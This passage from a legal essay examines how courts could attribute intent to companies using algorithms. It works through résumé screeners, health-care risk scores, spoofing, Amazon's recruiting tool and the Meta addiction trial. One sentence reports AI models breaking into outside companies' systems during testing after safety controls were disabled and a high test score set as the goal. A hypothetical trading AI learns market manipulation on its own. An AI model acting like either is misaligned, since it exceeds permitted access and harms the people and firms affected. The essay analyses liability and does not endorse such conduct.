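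The case supports the theory less strongly than these passages suggest. The statute already directs courts to look at systems, and three of the judges thought it did not require the disputed intention. Many people also knew what was happening. The College's chief executive admitted shortly before trial that he had been knowingly concerned in the wrongdoing, and the courts found that Blake Wills, the parent company's chief operating officer, had been too. As in the Bank of New England case, a court that looked only at what individuals knew and intended would probably have found enough to hold the organization liable.

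### The Law Commission's doubts

The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, considered both Australian ideas in a 2022 paper on corporate crime. According to Bant and Faugno, it rejected corporate culture as too unclear and too hard to prove. It was more receptive to systems intentionality, but suggested only that lawmakers might later try it in particular offences. It doubted that courts could infer a mental state for something without a mind, and asked how the theory would establish what a company knows.

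The Commission tested the theory with an example. A company's head of customer relations knows that a debtor is about to default. Its finance director knows that the company will fail without the payment. Its chair, who does not know about the default, announces that the company is sound. Bant and Faugno answer that the company does not know the announcement is false, because the two employees' roles are not part of one coordinated process. They would say it spoke recklessly or was wilfully blind if it had arrangements that kept bad news from the board. This answer is sensible, but it makes the theory narrower than its critics might expect, because the theory does not cover a company whose departments simply never talked.

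### Wal-Mart's culture

American employment lawyers have also argued from corporate culture. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes*, women held about 70% of the retailer's hourly jobs but only 33% of its management jobs. The plaintiffs tried to connect the decisions of thousands of local managers by arguing that Wal-Mart had a strong, uniform culture that allowed bias against women to influence those decisions.

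The women's main expert on Wal-Mart's culture, the sociologist William Bielby, had studied the company's personnel practices and testified that its culture made it "vulnerable" to gender bias. But he could not say whether stereotyped thinking determined 0.5% of its employment decisions or 95%. Justice Scalia, writing for a majority of five on this point, thought this left the evidence "worlds away" from proof of a general policy of discrimination. Wal-Mart's written policy forbade sex discrimination. The only companywide practice the women had identified was letting local managers make these decisions, which Scalia regarded as the opposite of a uniform practice. The women also offered about 120 personal accounts, one for every 12,500 members of the class.

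Justice Ginsburg, dissenting with three others, noted that senior managers often called female employees "little Janie Qs". She thought that giving mostly male managers unchecked discretion in such a culture could itself be the common practice.

The ruling decided whether the women could sue as a class. It left open whether culture can ever prove an employer's intent, but it showed that a general account of culture does little to explain particular decisions.

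Scalia wanted "some glue" holding together the reasons for all the decisions, and a single screening model supplies it, like the "unified policy" in Mobley's case. Bielby's problem also becomes manageable, because an expert can rerun the model without the employment-gap feature and count how many results change. But the model only gives the decisions a common cause, and the Wal-Mart women were also trying to show a common attitude. To show that, plaintiffs would still need evidence of why the employer adopted or kept the model.

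### The employer's hiring system

In the résumé screener case, the employer's system includes the model, the threshold, any rule that rejects low scorers without human review, and any vendor defaults the employer leaves in place. Justice Gordon listed the default settings of automated programs among the evidence of a company's system. Edelman required that the people who control the company authorize the system. An HR director with that authority who signed the vendor's contract would have authorized the screener as a whole, but it is doubtful that she authorized a penalty of −0.3 that the vendor never showed her.

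Monitoring matters because it determines what the employer knows. If the HR analyst sends her pass rates every quarter to the person who decides whether to keep the screener, those figures are part of how the employer runs its hiring. If she calculated them only once, in her own spreadsheet, a court might still attribute her knowledge to the employer under respondeat superior, but it would be hard to say that the employer's system reveals that knowledge.

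Bant and Faugno argue that a missing step can also be part of a system's design, particularly when harm is inevitable without it. An employer that never tests for bias may therefore have built a system that does not correct itself. But a missing check may mean only that nobody thought of one. The College, by contrast, had removed safeguards after seeing what happened without them. The closest parallel would be an employer whose screener came with an alert for pass-rate ratios below four-fifths. Recruiters complain that the alerts hold up hiring, the employer switches them off, and women go on passing at two-thirds of the men's rate. Switching off the alerts would be far better evidence of intent than never having had them.

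The shelved variant belongs to the vendor's system, so the relevant evidence is the vendor's release procedure. If the vendor always ships the most accurate model without looking at pass rates, that practice is some evidence of recklessness but very little evidence that the vendor wanted to exclude women.

Bant and Edelman would probably disagree about the employer's purpose. The screener is apt to pass fewer women and does so every time, so after several rounds of hiring Bant's test would let a court find that the employer intended the gap. Edelman would ask what purpose the gap served. The College needed the unsuitable students because their debts produced its revenue, but the employer gains nothing from rejecting more women. The variant would have given it 540 candidates to choose from instead of 500. The gap is a side effect, so under Edelman's test the employer did not intend it.

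*Feeney* leads to the same answer. Massachusetts's preference for veterans also reliably kept women out, so Bant's test would have allowed the Supreme Court to find intent where it refused to. An American court would have to reject that part of her theory or depart from *Feeney*. Recklessness would be easier to show, but under Title VII it matters only for punitive damages, once a plaintiff has proved intentional discrimination.

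### Blaming a system

The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez argued against Peter French in 1983 that people carry out everything a company does, so only people can be morally responsible for it. A fine also falls on shareholders and employees who may have done nothing wrong.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit give a good reply to the first point in *Group Agency* (2011), where they show that a group can reach a conclusion that most of its members reject. Suppose three managers are deciding whether to keep a hiring tool, under a rule that the company keeps it if it is both accurate and fair. The first thinks it is both, the second thinks it is accurate but unfair, and the third thinks it is fair but inaccurate. If they vote on each question separately, two of the three find the tool accurate and two find it fair, so the company keeps it even though two of them would have dropped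 it. The company's reason for keeping the tool, that it is both accurate and fair, is real even though only one manager accepts it.

Edelman made a similar point with Australian football, in which the Fremantle Dockers can score without any Docker touching the ball if an opponent knocks it through. But the managers in the example did at least consider whether the tool was fair, whereas nobody at the employer considered whether to penalize career breaks. Group decisions can explain how a company comes to hold a view of its own, but they give little support for attributing a view to a company that made no decision.

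The objection that culture is too vague is stronger against section 12.3 than against Bant's theory. Bant and Faugno describe two ways experts examined the culture of Crown, an Australian casino company. One relied heavily on surveys of how staff experienced the company as a whole. The other looked at policies, rules and practices in the departments responsible for different kinds of misconduct. Bant's theory depends on the second kind of evidence, which a court can test much more easily. Evidence of that kind would also have helped the women who sued Wal-Mart more than a general account of the company's culture.

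Circularity is the hardest objection to answer. If a court identifies a system by what it does, and then holds that the company intended whatever the system does, no company could cause harm by accident. Bant replies that a system can misfire, for example when someone leaves out a step, and that the company may prove this. That reply works for conduct but less well for results, because people can describe the same system in several ways. They could accurately say that the screener ranks applicants by predicted ratings, that it turns away people with career breaks, or that it turns away more women than men, and only the last description mentions sex.

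To choose between them, a court needs evidence beyond how the system operates. The history of changes is probably the best source. The College changed its enrolment process just after agents complained and revenue fell, and that timing made its purpose fairly plain. An employer that installed a screener and never changed the settings has no such history.

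## Whether a model's design shows what its makers intended

Even if an employer has never changed its screener's settings, somebody designed the screener, and lawyers can examine that design. Sometimes a program's design leaves little doubt about its purpose. *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) describes the case of Coscia, a commodities trader. In 2017 the Seventh Circuit upheld his conviction, the first for spoofing with a high-speed trading program. Spoofing means placing orders that one plans to cancel, so that other traders react to demand that isn't there. Coscia had asked his programmer, Jeremiah Park, for a program that would act "[l]ike a decoy". Park wrote it to cancel the large orders after a short time, when another trader began to fill them, or once Coscia's small orders had gone through. An order that is canceled as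 soon as someone starts to fill it has hardly any honest use, and Park also testified about what Coscia had wanted.

A learned model has no hand-written rule that shows what its makers intended. Writers on the subject disagree about whether other parts of the design, such as the objective function, the training data and the safeguards, can serve as evidence of intent.

### A trading system told only to make money

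In Bathaee's main hypothetical, a designer builds a trading system out of neural networks and gives it one goal, profit, along with share prices, business news and a Twitter account. Within months it makes money consistently. It rapidly places and withdraws orders, and it retweets news articles before and after its trades. Then a share it often trades crashes within seconds, the system profits, and investors sue the designer for manipulating the market. He can truthfully answer that he never told it to retweet anything or to place phantom orders. Its code contains nothing like Park's cancellation rules.

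Bathaee thinks tests of intent will almost never succeed against a system like this. If a law requires that the defendant intended the effect, the designer will say he could not foresee it. Laws that depend on someone's reasons have a similar problem. Suppose a bank publishes house values that its model produced, and they prove wrong. Investors may have to show that the bank didn't believe the values, and the bank will reply that it trusted a carefully tested system. Bathaee includes the constitutional test of discriminatory intent, which *Feeney* applied, among the tests he calls gatekeepers, because a plaintiff who can't satisfy them may be unable to bring the claim at all.

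These tests fail more badly the more opaque the model is. With what Bathaee calls a strong black box, nobody can find out which inputs mattered, even afterwards. Probing a weak black box can give a rough ranking of its inputs by importance. A neural-network version of the résumé screener would probably be a weak one, since an expert could rerun it without the employment gaps to see how its results change.

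He proposes a sliding scale. Courts would keep the existing tests where a model only assists a human decision. Where a model acts on its own, liability would depend on how transparent it is, what limits its makers or users placed on it, and how closely they monitored it. If the résumé screener rejected people without human review, this approach would favor holding the employer liable, because nobody limited the effect of the gap penalty or acted on the HR analyst's figures.

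Bathaee's argument is most convincing when a system is first deployed, because its users can later learn what it does even if they never learn how. A designer who restarts a trading system after it has caused a crash can hardly call the next crash unforeseeable. His design also counts against him. A trading system may need to read Twitter, but it doesn't need to post there, and a court could fairly ask why he allowed it to.

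### A target that anyone could read

Opacity played little part in the racial bias that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in 2019 in an algorithm that helped choose patients for extra support in managing their care. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, describes the algorithm as representative of tools that affect roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Its designers used past health-care costs as the target, though they could have used a measure of illness. As a result, Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same support.

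In a made-up example, two patients, Anna and Beth, have the same illnesses. Last year's treatment cost $9,000 for Anna and $6,500 for Beth, who had more trouble getting to see a doctor. The program admits anyone whose predicted cost is above $8,000. If the model predicts costs accurately, the program will admit Anna and turn Beth away. If Black patients are in Beth's position more often than white patients, they will need to be sicker than white patients to get in, even if the model has no information about race.

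Training the model to predict patients' bills was a design choice, and anyone who had the patients' diagnoses and bills could have compared them without examining the model's internal workings. But the choice doesn't reveal why the designers made it. A company that wanted to help the sickest people, and used bills as a convenient measure of sickness, would have trained the same model as a company that wanted to hold down next year's spending. Either company could have done so without thinking about race, but the model would be a mistake by the first company and would be working as planned for the second.

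The ordinary tests would mostly apply to this case under Bathaee's scale, because the part of the design that caused the harm was transparent. A court applying them would probably find no intent to discriminate. The designers would argue that they had not looked, a defence that does not depend on machine learning.

### An algorithm in an employee's job

If tests of intent do fail against learned models, a company can reduce its liability by automating. Diamantis, who had earlier criticized respondeat superior, tries to close this gap in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020). He argues that the law must sometimes treat companies as if they "know" what is on their servers and "intend" what their automated systems decide. He relies on the philosophical theory that Perrier later used to score corporate knowledge, and concludes that a company's mind can include its algorithms.

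A 2019 post on Oxford Law Blogs gives a short version of the argument that, when a company uses an algorithm to do an employee's job, the law should treat it as having the same mental state as a company whose employees behaved the same way. This doesn't require believing that the algorithm has a mind. The main reason given is that safe algorithms take years to build and test, and present law rewards companies for releasing them early by excusing the harm they do. The worry is reasonable, although companies have many other motives to automate, and saving on wages is probably a stronger one.

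Liability usually requires an act as well as a mental state. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis 2021) gives the example of Wanda Holbrook, who was killed at a car plant in 2015 by an assembly robot that had entered an area where it should not have been. Her husband sued five robotics companies. He could not just claim that one of them had killed her, so he had to look for earlier negligence that led to her death. The law already treats employees' acts as the company's, because the company controls their conduct and benefits from it. Diamantis thinks both reasons apply equally to algorithms. Under the test in *Employed Algorithms* (2022), a company "employs" an algorithm if it substantially controls and substantially benefits from it, and is then liable for the algorithm as it would be for a human employee.

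Both companies in the résumé screener case might meet these conditions. The vendor controls the training and updates and earns the fees, while the employer sets the threshold and gets the shortlist. A court would have to decide whether an algorithm can have two employers, as temporary workers sometimes do.

Deciding what the employer intended is harder. Suppose the screener were a clerk who deducts 0.3 points for every employment gap and pays no attention to sex. If the clerk only followed a habit, his employer would not be liable for intentional discrimination, and under parity neither would the employer using the software. But a clerk who turned away 800 women would probably notice that the men were doing better, and the screener does not. It isn't clear from the proposal whether a court should imagine a clerk who sees only one application at a time or one who remembers them all, and the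 employer's knowledge depends on the answer.

The idea that a company knows what is on its servers helps more in the health-care case. If one organization held the diagnoses, the bills and the patients' race, a court could treat it as knowing that its Black patients were sicker at the same score. That would satisfy a law that requires knowledge but not one that requires purpose. In *Vicarious Liability for AI*, Diamantis (2023) himself concludes that most of the available models for holding companies liable for their algorithms fail the criteria he sets out.

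### The loaded die

Hilbert argues that there is no gap between human intention and a model's output. Every learning system needs an objective function before it can learn anything, and a person chooses it. He divides a model's life into five layers, starting with that choice at layer 0. At layer 1 the developer selects the data and trains the model. At layer 2 a company deploys the model and chooses its settings, audience and safeguards. Layer 3 is the user's instructions, and layer 4 is the continuing duty to watch for harm and correct it. People make the decisions at every layer, so he considers the chain of intention unbroken. It would break only if a system could replace its objective with one that owed nothing to earlier human input, which he says no present system can do. If another model supplies the training signal, the chain gets longer but does not break.

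A court would then ask three questions at each layer: whether this party made the decision, whether the decision foreseeably caused the harm, and how much of the responsibility the party should bear. Hilbert grades that responsibility by comparing a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides, whose odds its developers shaped. Someone who makes a die with only one face knows how it will land, so he intends the outcome. Someone who makes a fair six-sided die chooses the odds but not any particular roll. If a rare sequence of rolls causes harm, the maker is at most reckless or negligent about it, depending on what he could foresee, and a clear warning may shift the responsibility to the person rolling.

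The arithmetic of the example is worth checking. The harm occurs when any number comes up five times in a row, and Hilbert puts the chance at 0.01%. That is roughly the chance for one chosen number, (1/6)⁵. For any number it is

(1/6)⁴ = 1/1296 ≈ 0.08%.

Suppose 10,000 people each roll the die five times. The chance that nobody gets five in a row is then

(1 − 1/1296)^10,000 ≈ 0.0004.

A maker who sells that many dice can be practically certain that someone will be harmed, though he can't say who. Read literally, the *Model Penal Code*'s definition of knowledge might cover him. Most people would resist that conclusion, because a firm that builds enough bridges can be equally certain that a worker will die, and nobody thinks it kills him knowingly. It matters whether the risk was justified, and recklessness requires an unjustifiable risk, while knowledge doesn't. So Hilbert's lower grade for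 rare harms seems right.

The disparities in the two test cases are consistent, unlike rare rolls. The screener passes fewer women in every large batch of applicants, and the health-care algorithm systematically disadvantaged Black patients. These models are more like loaded dice that their makers never tested. Under Hilbert's approach, the health-care designers would probably bear the largest share of responsibility, at layer 0, for choosing cost as the target. For the screener, a court would look at the vendor's choice of managers' ratings as a target, at layers 0 and 1, and at the employer's failure to act on its pass rates, at layer 4.

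In 2026, several AI models broke into outside companies' systems during testing. Hilbert traces one break-in to an operator that had disabled safety controls and set a high test score as the goal.

Hilbert's evidence that courts already think this way is mixed. In *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms*, a judge treated engagement maximization and beauty filters as product choices, and a jury later found that Meta and Google had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". This suggests that jurors will infer a culpable state of mind in a case about a product's design, although the verdict doesn't show how much they relied on the design and how much on other evidence. Hilbert also writes that a court in *Mobley v. Workday* held a company liable as a principal for its AI agent, but the court has only let the case proceed and has not held anyone liable.

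A larger difficulty is that this account measures fault in taking risks. Liability under it doesn't require that anyone intended the particular output, only that people's intentional decisions made that kind of output a foreseeable risk. This standard is sensible, but someone can intentionally choose a target and be merely careless about its effects. The unbroken chain of intention shows whose decisions to examine, and the court then judges those decisions by what each person knew or should have known. Hilbert's method would therefore suit a claim for negligence or a defective product, but it would not give the woman with the employment gap a claim for intentional discrimination.

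### Ends, means and side effects

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, whom Hilbert quotes in his defence, rightly thought it nonsense to deny intending "the means you take to your chosen end". But the question for a model's makers is usually whether they intended its side effects, which criminal lawyers treat differently from means. Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) turns the lawyers' categories into definitions precise enough to apply to a program or a person.

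In slightly simplified form, let *a* be what someone does, *x* a result, and P the probability by that person's own estimate, since the law asks what the accused believed. A person directly intends *x* by doing *a* if four conditions hold. She could have done something else. She could observe or infer *x*. She believed that *a* could cause *x*. Finally, either she aimed at *x*, or there was some alternative *a′* with

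P(*x* given *a′*) < P(*x* given *a*).

A person can intend an unlikely result. An assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss still intends to hit. Someone who intends a result also intends every step necessary for it.

Oblique intent covers side effects. A person obliquely intends *x* if she directly intends some other result *y* by doing *a*, and either

P(*x* given *a*) ≈ 1 or P(*x* given *a* and *y*) ≈ 1.

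Ashton's example is a man who hides a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. Suppose he thinks it has a 10% chance of going off. He intends the payout, and he intends the explosion because he can't get the payout without it. The passengers' deaths don't help him get the payout, and they are only 10% likely when he plants the bomb. But they are almost certain if the bomb explodes, so he obliquely intends them. His intent is the same even if the bomb is a dud or the police sold him a fake, because only his own estimate counts.

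However, the clause about alternatives is too broad. The man could have left the bomb at home, which would have made the deaths less likely, so under the definition he directly intends them and the category of oblique intent becomes redundant. A woman who drives to the office when she could have walked would directly intend any crash she knew was possible. Ashton recognizes part of this problem, noting that a self-driving car trying to avoid every bad outcome might never leave the garage. The existence of a safer alternative is better treated as evidence that someone aimed at an outcome than as the definition of aiming at it.

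A small decision shows what is at stake for the screener. Suppose the vendor's product manager has both models' pass rates in hand and must release one for a client that expects 1,000 men and 1,000 women like the earlier applicants. Let *x* be the result that women pass at less than four-fifths of the men's rate. Allowing for ordinary chance variation,

P(*x* given the current model) ≈ 0.99

P(*x* given the variant) ≈ 0.16.

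The manager releases the current model to meet a deadline, and *x* is almost certain to result, so the manager obliquely intends *x*. English courts have accepted oblique intent as sufficient for murder in some cases, but it does not meet *Feeney*'s test, which requires purpose. Two judges could agree on every fact about the manager and still disagree about whether the law should require more than near certainty.

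Ashton also describes a rival definition, by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, that comes closer to *Feeney*. Roughly, people intend an outcome if they would have acted differently had it been impossible. If the current model could not have produced a gap but was otherwise the same, a manager worried about a deadline would still have released it, so that manager did not intend the gap. A manager who wanted fewer women would have lost the reason for choosing it, and so did intend the gap. Ashton objects that under this definition the plane bomber did not intend the deaths. That is a strong objection in the law of murder, but the definition roughly matches the line the Supreme Court drew in discrimination law.

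The health-care designers differ from the product manager. If they never compared costs with illness, they did not think it almost certain that Black patients would need to be sicker than white patients to qualify for the same help, so they did not intend that result even obliquely. Anyone who read the 2019 study and kept using cost as the target did know this, so their intent would be different even though the design was the same.

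Ashton's third category, ulterior intent, concerns future acts. A person has it if she is already committed to doing *a* in some possible future situation and would intend *x* by doing it then. The category suits software because a program with fixed rules is a commitment of this kind. If the EEOC's allegations against iTutorGroup were true, whoever entered the age limits already intended to reject older applicants who had not yet applied. The person who releases the résumé screener is also committed in advance, but to marking down people with employment gaps. The screener itself can't have ulterior intent, because Ashton's definitions require an agent to be able to predict the results of its own actions, and the screener only predicts a rating.

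Anscombe's point about means might still apply to the designers if a disparity helps the model meet its objective. A court can test this by asking how much accuracy a model would lose if its makers removed the disparity. The health-care model would lose some, since patients like Beth really did cost less. The screener would lose almost nothing, as the shelved variant shows. So the disparity in health care looks more like a means than the disparity in hiring does. This is awkward, because a disparity that makers could remove without losing accuracy is the hardest to excuse but the least likely to be anyone's means to an end. The argument from means therefore can't be the whole basis for blaming the makers of learned models. Even in health care, scoring low-cost patients low served the designers' objective, and race came in only because of who those patients were.

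### What the parts of a design can prove

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a more systematic way for courts to read a system's design. They substitute three features of an AI system for things courts usually look for in people. Goal-directedness stands in for intent, capacity for prediction for foresight, and safety architecture for the standard of care. A court would then draw a graph of how the people, companies and AI systems involved influenced one another, and use it to divide the blame. Mukherjee and Chang call this approach a legal fiction. The AI has no legal personality, and courts would examine it to find the human choices behind it.

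Their main worry is AI agents. In one example, a user asks a system called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and it launches other bots that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's request was lawful, and nobody can sue the bots. It makes sense to ask what goal such a system pursued and what it could predict.

The method is less useful for the résumé screener. The screener's goal is to match managers' past ratings, which is not evidence of anyone's attitude to women, and it predicts only the rating. The lack of a check on pass rates by sex is more informative. The health-care algorithm would be similar, since its goal was cost and it had no comparison against illness. In both cases a court would have good evidence of carelessness but little evidence of purpose. Like Bant's systems intentionality, the method works best where somebody removed a safeguard that had been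 working.

Occasionally a design is stronger evidence of intent. Park's cancellation rules were damning because their only purpose was to deceive, and a learned model can contain something similar. Suppose that the vendor's engineers added the employment-gap feature by hand after seeing the pass rates, and that dropping it leaves the screener's accuracy on new applicants unchanged. The feature would then keep many women out without serving the stated goal, so a court could reasonably ask why it was there. Intent would still be an inference, since an engineer might have kept a useless feature out of habit, but Coscia was convicted on the same inference.

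A feature that improves accuracy may do so as a stand-in for sex. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, separates several meanings of "proxy". An input may be associated with a protected trait closely enough that someone could use it to guess the trait. A model may use that input. The model may also use it *because* of the association. Employment gaps in the screener fit the first two descriptions, and a further experiment can help determine whether they fit the third.

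Imagine that managers never cared about career breaks and simply rated women 0.75 points lower than men. Suppose also that, at every level of experience, women made up 80% of past employees with a gap and 40% of those without. If the trainer doesn't have access to sex, it will give the gap a weight of

−0.75 × (0.80 − 0.40) = −0.3,

because having a gap makes it likelier that the employee was a woman. If an expert now adds sex to the inputs and trains the model again, the weight on the gap falls to zero and sex takes a weight of −0.75. But if the managers had been marking down career breaks, whoever took them, the weight on the gap would stay at −0.3. The original model is the same in both situations, down to the last decimal place, and only retraining tells them apart.

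The experiment can show that the screener was penalizing women through a proxy for sex. That would be much stronger evidence of what caused the rejections than the pass rates alone, and it might identify the managers' prejudice as the source. It would not show that the vendor's engineers knew. A vendor could run the comparison in an afternoon, but the company's files, not the model, would show whether anyone did and what they said about the result.

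## How internal records show what an organization knew

The standard list of what courts look for in such files comes from *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977). Arlington Heights, a Chicago suburb, had about 64,000 residents in 1970, of whom 27 were Black. A nonprofit developer wanted to build 190 racially integrated townhouses there for people on low and moderate incomes, but the land was zoned for single-family houses. The village refused to rezone it, and the developer sued.

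In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), a developer claimed that a village had discriminated by refusing to rezone land for racially integrated housing. The Supreme Court held that unequal effects are a starting point but rarely prove discriminatory purpose by themselves. Judges should also look at the history behind a decision, the events leading up to it, and any departure from the usual procedure or from the considerations that normally decide such questions. Statements that the decision-makers made at the time, in minutes or reports, may be highly relevant. Justice Powell wrote that if the site had always been zoned for apartments and the village had switched it to single-family houses on learning of the project, "we would have a far different case". But the single-family zoning dated from 1959, the village had held extra hearings for the developer,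 and the officials' recorded remarks were almost all about zoning, so the Court found that the developer had not proved discriminatory purpose.

The ruling concerned a government, but lower courts also use the list in employment cases. It suits software well because developers date and version almost everything. Suppose the résumé screener's version history shows the employment-gap feature in the earliest draft, and a bias test some weeks later finds that women pass at 0.67 of the men's rate. The disparity then looks like a side effect that somebody discovered. Suppose instead that the early drafts lack the feature and women pass at 0.86 of the men's rate, but after someone adds the feature, the ratio falls to 0.67 and accuracy doesn't improve. The finished model is the same, but the second history resembles Powell's example of a sudden rezoning.

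To interpret a departure from procedure, a court needs to know how often the organization follows that procedure. If a vendor requires a fairness review before each release and skipped it only for the model at issue, the court should ask why. If the vendor skips the review nine times out of ten, skipping it again is weak evidence about this model, though the habit is some evidence about the vendor.

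### The paper trail of a model

Each kind of record bears on a different rung of the ladder of mental states.

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Purpose, if someone wrote the unlawful aim down, such as an upper age limit | Aims that nobody wrote down |
| Choice of target | Knowledge, if the notes mention that the target is skewed | Whether anyone wanted the skew |
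| Feature list | Knowledge that the model used an input; purpose, if the notes give a protected trait as the reason | Why an input is there, if the list has only names |
| Bias test | Knowledge of a gap, from the day someone read the result | The cause of the gap and the reason for keeping the model |
| Threshold memo | Knowledge of what each cutoff would do, and sometimes purpose | Reasons the writer left out |
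| Model card | The vendor's knowledge of the limits it lists | Whether the deployer read it |
| Datasheet | Knowledge of who is missing from the data | Whether the omission changed any result |
| Complaints | Awareness of a risk, and so recklessness if staff ignored them | Whether the complaint was right |
| Monitoring logs | Continuing knowledge, if someone reviewed them | What anyone knew, if nobody opened them |

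The threshold memo is probably the most useful of these to a plaintiff, because it is the one record in which a person is likely to have set out the options and chosen between them. An HR manager might write that a lower cutoff would raise the women's pass rate to 82% of the men's but give recruiters 300 more résumés to read, and then keep the old cutoff. She would have known about the gap and accepted it to save time, which under *Feeney* is acting "in spite of" the effect. If she had instead written that she was keeping it because the sales team would rather work with men, the same cutoff would be intentional discrimination.

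### Model cards and datasheets

Researchers invented two of these records to make models easier to compare and use safely, without lawsuits particularly in mind. Timnit Gebru and colleagues first circulated *Datasheets for Datasets* in 2018. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where a component comes with a sheet describing its operating limits and test results. Their datasheet is a long questionnaire in which a dataset's creators explain why they assembled it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, and what it should not be used for. Several questions concern people, including whether the data identify groups by age or sex and whether anything about the dataset's composition could lead to unfair treatment.

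*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card, a short document to accompany a trained model. It covers the model's intended uses, the uses its makers consider out of scope, its training and evaluation data, and its decision thresholds. The paper's main new idea was that developers should report performance separately for different groups, and for combinations such as older women, instead of giving one average.

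A vendor that filled in such a card for the screener would create a dated record of what it knew. If it sent the card to the employer, the employer would have trouble denying that it had at least been warned, although the vendor's test population might be very different from the employer's applicants.

Most developers disclose much less. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) analyzed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The cards usually described training, but fewer than one in five had a completed limitations section, and evaluation sections were about as rare. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores the largest developers out of 100 on what they make public. Their average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. The fall is hard to interpret because the index's makers changed the questions and added companies between editions. They found developers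 especially secretive about training data and about what happens after release.

Neither study covers commercial hiring tools, whose vendors mostly publish no model card. A missing card is poor evidence of what the vendor knew, since the vendor may never have run the test or may have run it and not published the result. A plaintiff therefore usually needs the vendor's internal records.

### A client who asked for a decoy

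In the prosecution of Michael Coscia, the spoofing case described earlier, the records and the testimony supported each other. The statute makes the intent to cancel part of the offence, so prosecutors had to prove what Coscia meant to do when he placed each order, even though honest traders also cancel orders all day. According to the law firm Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge*, the court distinguished lawful traders, who cancel because of something that happens after they place an order, from spoofers, who never mean the order to go through.

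The trading logs show that other traders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange filled 35.61% of Coscia's small orders and 0.08% of his large ones, according to the National Law Review, so a small order was about 445 times as likely to be filled. On another exchange, he accounted for 96% of all Brent oil futures cancellations during the two months he used the software there.

Jeremiah Park, who wrote the cancellation rules, testified that the large orders were there to "pump [the] market", which was evidence of intent that those figures alone might not have provided. Justia's *United States v. Coscia* (2017) records that the jury convicted Coscia of spoofing and commodities fraud, and that he was sentenced to 36 months.

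The case was unusually easy for two reasons. Coscia both commissioned the program and used it, so nobody had to ask whose intent counted, and Park could describe the instructions Coscia gave him. If Park had instead trained a model to make money and it had learned the same trick, prosecutors would have had the 0.08% figure but no instructions. They would have needed to show that someone read that figure in the logs, understood it and left the program running.

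### What Amazon's engineers found

There is plenty of evidence that people at Amazon knew its abandoned recruiting tool disadvantaged women, but none that they intended it to. Dastin's 2018 Reuters report drew on five people familiar with the project. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, each recognising some 50,000 terms, and trained them on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The engineers found that the system marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which male engineers used more often.

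Before the team found the bias in 2015, a critic could accuse the company of carelessness at most. After that, the company knew about the bias, because detecting such faults was part of its engineers' job. The engineers tried to correct the models and the company later dropped the tool, which suggests that it did not want to exclude women.

Dastin's sources told him that Amazon's recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone, while Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. No court considered the question, but if a rejected woman could have shown that a recruiter followed a low rating in 2016, the engineers' findings would have helped her prove that Amazon knew the ratings were biased. She would still have needed more evidence to show purpose.

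### Instagram and YouTube before a jury

The fullest recent test of internal records as evidence of what a company knew is *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms*, which reached a verdict in Los Angeles on March 25, 2026. K.G.M., a 20-year-old Californian, began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial*). She blamed endless feeds, autoplay, notifications and similar features for compulsive use that worsened her depression. Jurors had to ignore the content of the posts because a federal law, Section 230, largely shields platforms from liability for what users post. Her lawyers therefore focused on how the companies designed their products and what they knew about them.

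Her lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed the jury many internal documents. In a 2018 presentation, Meta staff wrote that to "win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens", though Instagram's minimum age is 13. *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reported that, according to the same presentation, long-term retention was nearly four times as high for people who joined Facebook at 11 as for people who joined at 20. Insiders described the algorithm as tuned to maximize engagement "in a maximally principle-less way". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told Congress in 2024 that he did not give Instagram's teams goals for time spent. Lanier produced documents with such goals, mostly from 2017 and 2018, and Zuckerberg replied that the company had since dropped them.

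Other documents concerned harm. Lanier said Project Myst, a Meta survey of 1,000 teenagers and their parents, showed that children who had been through trauma or stress were especially vulnerable to addiction and that parental controls made little difference. *Google lawyer on YouTube* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that in the opening statements he also used Google documents that likened some of the company's products to a casino.

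The evidence about beauty filters is closest to the kind of sequence *Arlington Heights* describes. Meta had temporarily banned filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and in 2019 its executives debated whether to lift the ban. Zuckerberg decided to let users make most such filters, while Instagram would neither make nor recommend them. Feiner (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg and his Ray-Ban entourage have their day in court*, reports that Zuckerberg testified that he had reviewed the research and found the evidence of harm too weak to justify restricting expression. Lanier showed him an email from another executive, who wrote that she respected the decision but disagreed with it, and that there "won't be hard data to prove causal harm for many years".

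None of this proves that anyone at Meta wanted children to suffer. Eric Goldman, a law professor interviewed in *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg Faces Jury in High-Stakes Civil Trial in Los Angeles* (Bansal, 2026), said nobody disputed that Meta sought engagement. The plaintiff also had to show that the company had addicted its users in a way the law recognizes.

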